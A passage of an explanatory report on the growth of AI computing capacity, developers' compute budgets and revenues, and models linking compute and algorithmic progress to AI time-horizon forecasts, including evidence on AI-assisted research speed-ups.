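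Computing capacity can grow faster than the number of chip factories. TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and newer designs do more work per chip. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of those shipments doubled. AI chips can also take factory space from other products, though less of that space remains. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already provides 66% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones provide 22%.

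Memory chips are scarce too. An AI chip needs a lot of fast memory to supply it with data, and the companies that make this memory also make the memory in phones and computers. In January 2026 Macquarie Capital expected smartphone sales to fall 11.6% that year because of the shortage, according to Longport. The market researcher IDC now expects a fall of about 14%, Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity.

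AI companies can usually outbid phone makers, so the shortage has mostly meant higher prices for them, which added to Microsoft's planned spending for 2026. Higher prices still slow growth in capacity, because a company with a fixed budget can buy fewer machines.

### Builders and neighbours

There is less evidence on construction labour. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, calls the shortage of electricians "a key bottleneck". That is plausible, since many large sites need the same skilled workers at once. But published figures on late projects, including those on suppliers' late deliveries to Microsoft, rarely separate delays caused by a lack of workers from those caused by a lack of power or equipment. Builders can wait years for transformers and transmission lines, which is another reason they generate electricity on site.

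Local opposition also slows construction. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted 16 American projects worth $64 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025. Most were delayed. Some places have since stopped approving data centres, and developers are suing. The newsletter Faster, Please! links to a Heatmap story about lawsuits that call such moratoria unconstitutional.

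A developer blocked in one county can usually try another, so local opposition has mainly affected where companies build. Moving still delays the project, because the developer has to find new land and power and apply for new permits. Opposition would slow growth much more if whole states with plentiful power adopted moratoria.

### Why bigger projects could slow growth

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that computing capacity would grow more slowly as projects became larger, even if no single shortage stopped them. A thousand times more computing would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much it would earn. Investors therefore prefer to expand in stages, checking after each stage whether the new AI products make enough money to justify the next. Larger stages take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to find out.

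Edelman and Ho estimated the lead time at different levels of investment:

| Main task | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
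| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, or about a year for each of the four tenfold increases.

Their main example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity in 2025. They assumed it was growing 2.2-fold a year, because OpenAI's spending on computing had risen from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

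A simple model gives almost the same dates. Suppose OpenAI expands in rounds, multiplying its stock by 2.2 each time, and finishes one round before starting the next. The first round takes a year, and later ones take longer:

length of round in years = 1 + log₁₀(stock at the start of the round ÷ $15 billion)

The logarithm counts the tenfold increases so far. A round that starts at $150 billion, for example, takes two years.

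| Value of OpenAI's stock | Every round takes one year | Rounds get longer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 |
| $33 billion | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| $73 billion | mid-2027 | late 2027 |
| $160 billion | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
| $351 billion | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2033 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2034 |

The delay is about four months after two rounds but more than three years after five, because a late finish postpones every later round.

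The projected date depends heavily on how much lead time each tenfold increase adds. Edelman and Ho put it at about a year in one place and eight months in another, and they think four months is plausible. In the simple model, computing capacity would reach a trillion dollars' worth in mid-2033 if each tenfold increase added eight months, and in early 2032 if it added four.

### Did 2026 fit the argument?

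Edelman and Ho raised several objections themselves. xAI built the first Colossus cluster in only 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could help speed up construction. Large sites also open in phases, so investors can see some results early. Abilene's first building was running more than a year before its last.

Companies don't have to finish one project before starting the next. If they keep placing larger orders on schedule, a longer lead time delays each delivery but doesn't permanently slow growth. Companies did this often in 2026. OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus while most of its earlier Stargate sites were still under construction, and Anthropic committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing. Both acted long before anyone could know what that capacity would earn.

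Spending also grew faster than Edelman and Ho had assumed. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

This shows that the estimate of 2.2-fold growth was too low, but it is a weak test of the lead-time argument, because longer lead times would cause hardly any delay in the first two years. With threefold growth, the simple model reaches a trillion dollars' worth sooner, in early 2029 if rounds stay the same length and at the end of 2031 if they get longer, so longer lead times still add more than two years.

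The two developers' computing capacity was also growing faster than the world's supply of new capacity, which rose about 2.5-fold a year. They could do this by taking a larger share of the supply. Their share can't rise indefinitely, so their growth will eventually have to slow unless the supply grows faster.

### The next two years and 2030

Capacity will probably keep growing quickly through 2028. Many of the data centres due by then are already under construction, and TSMC's new fabs should add to the supply of chips. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but AI shares fell that autumn. Delays at individual sites are the more likely problem. Most last months, but some last more than a year where power is short.

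The current pace looks much harder to sustain until 2030. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold and computing per watt improves 1.4-fold each year, power demand grows about 1.8-fold. It would pass 100 GW around the start of 2028 and reach about 570 GW by the end of 2030, more than half the peak capacity of the American grid. Demand would rise by about 250 GW in 2030 alone, twice the yearly supply of gas turbines that Jefferies expects by then.

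If the United States accounted for even half of those 570 GW, it would need almost three times the 100 GW that Epoch AI planned for. Epoch AI's case that the country can find enough power therefore assumes that growth will slow.

Analysts expect the largest companies' capital spending to stay roughly level from 2027 to 2030, which would also slow the growth of computing capacity. If cost per gigawatt stays flat too, the capacity these companies add each year would grow only as fast as computing per watt, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

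## Did more computing power win the race between developers?

The developer with the most computing power did not reliably have the best model or the fastest-growing business. OpenAI probably had the most at the end of 2025, but by late 2026 Anthropic, which had started with less, was earning more. xAI carried out the largest known training run to produce Grok 4, which had no clear lead over other models. Capacity still mattered because it limited how many customers a developer could serve and how many experiments its researchers could run.

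### How much each developer could use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five developers used for research, training and inference, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and DeepMind's likely share |
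| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate, spending, known sites |
| Meta's AI division | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and the division's likely share |
| xAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | The size of the Colossus sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over time. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to H100e by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips for each year. Power tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled because of newer chips.

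OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which gives a rough check. If the company had an average of a million H100e over the year, it paid about $1.80 per H100e per hour. That price is plausible, since Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips.

The main figure for Anthropic's capacity comes from OpenAI, which told its investors in spring 2026 that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 GW, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, but other evidence doesn't suggest that the estimate is too low. Anthropic spent only a little over 40% as much on computing as OpenAI in 2025, which would imply an even bigger gap in capacity, though Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. Amazon's New Carlisle site alone gave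 it the equivalent of almost 500,000 H100s by December.

xAI is the easiest to estimate because it owned most of what it used. The two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e between them, and xAI reportedly had smaller sites in Portland and Georgia.

It is hard to work out how much of Google's and Meta's computing capacity their AI laboratories could use. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 4 million were installed. Its cloud business took about half of the installed capacity, but used some of that to run Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 it was using about half of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements, and Meta then shifted more towards frontier AI. DeepMind could therefore have been well ahead of OpenAI in computing power or well behind it, while Meta was probably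 not in the lead.

The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to the two developers' models. Including those chips would add roughly 25% to each total.

### Budgets for 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bill, 2025 | $16 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Computing bill, 2026 | $50 billion planned | $18.8 billion by the end of September |
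| Annualised revenue, end of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| Annualised revenue, November 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the $50 billion figure in court testimony. Anthropic's 2025 figure is an Epoch AI estimate reported in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), and Anthropic's 2026 figure is from the research firm Sacra.

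If Anthropic spends at least as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, its spending for the year will be about $29 billion or more, close to 60% of what OpenAI plans to spend.

Forecasts differ on how much power OpenAI and Anthropic will have at the end of 2026. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW and that its own lead was "widening". Other forecasts that Epoch AI cites put both companies at 5 to 6 GW, which would mostly eliminate OpenAI's lead.

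### Where the capacity goes

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to R&D, which had taken only about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

Final training runs are only a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu reached their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai by comparing each company's R&D computing bill with the cost of training the models it released. They calculated that cost as follows:

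cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s that use 16-bit numbers and run at 35% of their peak speed. The run would take about 80 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026. The real cost could be several times higher because some kinds of training use chips much less efficiently.

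The share was small at OpenAI too, although its R&D computing budget was more than 20 times as large as either Chinese company's.

Denain and Wu also asked whether followers, which can copy what already works, need fewer experiments than leaders. MiniMax's higher share, about 23%, fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

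### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers improve it for particular kinds of work, often through reinforcement learning. With this method, the model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat the approaches that succeed.

Each main version of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5. It had released that model in February 2025, a few months before GPT-5.

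One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its GPUs for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed chips to answer users and test ideas. xAI's Colossus was probably the only site large enough for such a run at the time.

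OpenAI had also found that extra reinforcement learning could, for a while, improve its models about as much as a larger pretraining run, at a tiny fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Waiting another year for enough chips would have left OpenAI without a strong new model in a competitive market.

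Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support this explanation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, compared models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. Comparisons between the two companies' models are rough because the test settings differed.

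These results show that a large pretraining run was not always the best use of the chips, though reinforcement learning takes computing power too. Faster progress in pretraining also did not bring equally fast progress in capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

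### Did the largest run produce the best model?

Grok 4 is the clearest test. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI had the world's largest AI data centre for several months before the model's release. Yet the publication Transformer reported that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". He thinks better algorithms are hard to develop and that a company with money can easily spend it.

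That is only one case, and it can be read another way. xAI was much younger than its rivals, so it may have needed the extra computing power just to match them. If so, the computing power helped xAI even though it didn't put the company ahead.

In a second example, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of Grok 4's total. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes the efficiency to algorithmic progress. He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, which is a reason to be cautious about outsiders' estimates for other models.

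The comparison with Grok 4 is not quite fair, because Anthropic had up to a year and a half longer to improve its methods. "Most" also leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models are also the ones that took the most computing to train. More computing can still give a company a better model when its methods stay the same, even though the amount of computing is a poor guide to which company will be ahead.

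### DeepSeek's challenge

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had already raised doubts about the spending plans in January 2025. It released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had built R1 on its V3 model, and estimated that renting the chips for V3's final training run would cost about $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, as investors worried that developers would need far fewer chips.

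DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing the model. Such work takes most of the R&D computing budget at every company for which Denain and Wu had figures. A follower could also save money by learning from the leaders' published work and products.

American spending rose anyway, and the largest companies spent more in 2025 than they had forecast early that year. More efficient methods don't necessarily reduce demand for chips, because a developer with more chips can use the same methods to train a better model or serve more people.

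Lower prices also encourage people to use AI more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending still rose because usage grew faster. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Kim reports that the number of tokens customers processed through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, rose 15-fold in a year.

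The investors who sold Nvidia shares were therefore wrong about demand, at least through 2026. But DeepSeek showed that a company could get close to the leaders with far less computing power.

### Did capacity predict revenue?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more computing capacity than Anthropic and more than twice the revenue. By November 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown ninefold and OpenAI's about 2.4-fold, putting Anthropic ahead in revenue. Adjusting for their different accounting methods narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

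Anthropic's revenue had long been growing faster than OpenAI's. Since each company reached $1 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic's had grown 10-fold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI. Some of that difference is because Anthropic started later, in a larger market.

How the developers used their chips seems to have mattered more than how many they had. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and paying subscribers, and demand grew especially fast for its coding tools. OpenAI served hundreds of millions of people, many of whom paid nothing. Serving them may pay off eventually, but it was expensive. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats as reported rather than official.

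### The case for having more

OpenAI made the opposite argument to its investors in spring 2026, in a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." The company wrote that computing power had become "a product constraint", so a company without enough of it would struggle to serve customers and improve its products. A few months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticised some rivals for taking too much risk with their spending. Kim thought Anthropic's caution would hurt it, and complained that Claude was often unusable because too many people wanted to use it.

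Anthropic was short of computing power and had limited subscribers' weekly use of Claude since August 2025. In *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*, Parekh quotes a New York Times report in which Amodei said, in May 2026, that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power. That month Anthropic leased capacity at the Colossus sites, which belong to a direct competitor, for more than twice as much a year as it spent on all its computing in 2025.

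Anthropic's third-quarter costs included about $5 billion for short-term computing, Sacra reports, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Charges of $2 billion for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

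But the extra capacity increased revenue, which rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, while the computing bill rose by about $4.3 billion. Anthropic once took pride in spending less than its rivals, but it now wants much more capacity, including its own data centres. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

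Computing power also contributes to the algorithmic progress that made Claude cheaper to train. Researchers find better methods by testing many ideas, and each test uses chips, so a small final training run can depend on a very large research budget. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, but it lists computing for experiments among the things needed to develop them. Kaplan also describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

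More computing power can improve a model's results even after it has been trained. AISI, a British government institute that tests AI systems, built a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed the exercise until testers let the model process at least 30 million tokens. Developers with spare capacity can offer customers runs this long, while those short of chips have to ration them.

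### Which kind of advantage?

There is evidence that more computing power helped developers serve customers and do research, but not that it automatically gave them better models. Developers also often seem to have succeeded first and added capacity afterward. Anthropic's customers and investors gave it the money to rent more chips within months. xAI had plenty of chips but too few customers to use them all, and ended up renting many to Anthropic.

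A developer can catch up this way only while someone else has capacity to spare. If every large developer were short of capacity at once, those that had reserved chips years earlier could keep growing while the others waited. OpenAI's large commitments would then be worth much more than they appeared in late 2026, when its revenue had stopped growing.

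## What does the spending imply for AI timelines?

If AI capability keeps rising with computing power, progress should slow around the end of the decade, because analysts expect the largest companies' spending to level off after 2027. In one model, the slowdown delays AI that can do a month-long software task by four to seven years. But the model assumes that AI doesn't speed up AI research, and by late 2026 there was evidence that it does.

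### From dollars to capable models

Spending makes AI more capable only after several steps. Companies buy chips, developers get a share of them, and researchers get part of each developer's share. The researchers' experiments and training runs then produce better models.

The relationship between spending and chips is the easiest to measure, but even it isn't fixed. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capex has been growing about 70% a year and that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together, these trends should raise newly installed computing capacity about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), but it rose 2.7-fold in 2025. In 2026, higher memory prices tended to reduce the capacity each dollar bought.

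Any one developer's share of those chips is less certain. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, compared with threefold in each of the two years before. Each developer also has to divide its chips between research and customers, and a popular product can change that split within months.

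The step from R&D compute to capability is the hardest to predict. Predicting it requires a measure of capability, and forecasters often use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### A model linking compute to time horizons

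Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially over those years, so the trend lines alone can't show what would happen if compute slowed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to answer that. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the compute.
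2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. The yearly growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β, where E is experimental compute and A is efficiency. The exponent λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
3. If experimental compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into steady growth too. That is possible only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same rate, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.
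4. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates. Each 1% increase in effective compute (training compute times efficiency) must therefore have lengthened the time horizon by a constant percentage, γ.
5. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, all of this combines into one equation:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, training with ten times the compute and the same algorithms would lengthen a model's time horizon 2.8-fold. If the developer also had ten times the compute for experiments, better algorithms would eventually raise the gain to almost eightfold.

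If R&D compute went from doubling every six months to doubling once a year, its growth rate would halve. Under the equation, the growth rate of the time horizon would halve too, so its doubling time would rise from seven months to 14. Over five years, the time horizon would grow about 380-fold at the faster pace and about 20-fold at the slower one. Starting from one-hour tasks, AI would reach tasks of more than two working months in the first case and half a working week in the second.

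### The test and the forecast

If the model is right, a graph of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line for any set of AI models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every set. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of open models that come in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores.

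A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The largest models fell slightly below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so larger models had less text per parameter. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The researchers don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and other theories would also predict straight lines. It also doesn't test the most debatable part of the model, that experimental compute determines how fast algorithms improve. The test compares AI models that share the same algorithms, so it can only show how training compute affects capability.

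Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The model predicts that AI will reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

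The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI can do only shorter tasks at that level. It therefore has more doublings left when the slowdown begins, and each of those takes longer. The delay also increases if extra compute helps less at larger scales, as the Llama and Qwen results tentatively suggest. Allowing for that lengthens the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven.

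Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so the doubling time rises from seven months to about 13 instead of 14. But this calculation counts only people, and AI could add research labour much faster than a company can hire.

### Has progress followed the forecast?

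The predicted slowdown doesn't start until about 2028, so events in 2026 can't confirm or refute it. The budget the forecast is based on will also change. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, and nobody yet knows what it will spend in 2030.

On the old trend, time horizons double every seven months and reach one month (about 167 working hours) during 2029, which implies a time horizon of roughly two to five and a half hours in February 2026. For two models released that month, *Autonomy · Benchmarks · April 2026* (2026) lists METR results of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.8 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI, whose data Whitfill and colleagues used, was therefore slightly ahead of the trend, and Anthropic was far ahead.

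Going from 12 hours to a month takes 3.8 doublings. With that head start, AI would get there in mid-2030 rather than 2033, even if the doubling time had risen to 14 months immediately. At seven months per doubling, it would get there in spring 2028.

These long time horizons are uncertain, though. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, METR's older tasks are now mostly too easy to measure the 50% time horizon of the best models. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents newer tests.

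#### The acceleration of 2024

Other measures show faster progress too. Epoch AI found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 90% faster since April 2024. METR's time horizon has grown 40% faster since October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found a similar break. On simulated data with no acceleration, however, their method wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

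Later work makes a false alarm about acceleration less likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best explanation was that reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

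The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

The acceleration is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, because they assumed steady growth until 2025. A new training method seems to have made each unit of compute more useful, and a smooth equation can't predict when that will happen again. But compute could still matter. If the method caused a lasting shift to a five-month doubling time, halving the growth of compute could lengthen it to ten months.

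### Is AI already speeding up its own research?

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether something like this has begun. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees.

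*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if other companies' models are included.

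Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic estimated in a separate post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

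Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to expand its R&D compute too. Tadepalli uses this relationship:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If R&D compute also doubles, progress is twice as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic.

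The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement on the Epoch index roughly doubled only once for each company, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. In that case, the 2025 acceleration needn't be a sign that AI is improving itself.

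The industry's best scores fit that explanation. They rose from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, about 15 points a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a gain of about 14 points a year since November. Public models were still improving at the faster pace that began in 2024, but hadn't sped up again. METR also saw results for unreleased models, which may show a later speed-up.

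These explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning or extra R&D compute caused most of the speed-up, slower growth in compute should still delay progress by years. If AI labour caused it and keeps growing, the delay could be much shorter.

### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Algorithmic progress means needing less training compute to reach the same level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data in its definition as well as better algorithms. Estimates of its rate vary enormously, partly because researchers count different things.

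*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* covers only the core learning algorithm and finds less than a tenfold improvement since 2018. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. These models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about a fifty-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

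Whitfill et al. and Ho et al. compared the capability of leading models with the compute used to train them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the compute needed for the same result falls each year.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
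|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | about 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public data and designs, small models | about 1.9-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons of leading models | 3.5-fold (range 1.9 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

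The figure for Patel and Han is the product of their two gains, spread over six years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 30-fold, and algorithms account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year instead, they would account for about 44%.

In December 2026, Kaplan thought that algorithms had recently contributed most of the growth in capability. Some of that growth comes from reinforcement learning and doesn't show up in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is more than a year of progress at the pace since 2024.

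#### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Kaplan's view is compatible with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. Compute also matters because some algorithms help only when training runs are large.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests of several improvements on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, has delivered gains of 10-fold to 50-fold, but only at large scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes a study in which improvements that work equally well at any scale accounted for less than a tenth of the total gain.

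Scale-dependent algorithms make it harder for AI to improve itself without more chips, because small experiments would miss many of the best ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time, so most of the progress they record would have happened even if the runs had stayed the same size. Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the data that could settle the question.

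Better algorithms could also arrive in bursts. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a series of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, and that AI could help find them.

### What if a developer had a tenth of the compute?

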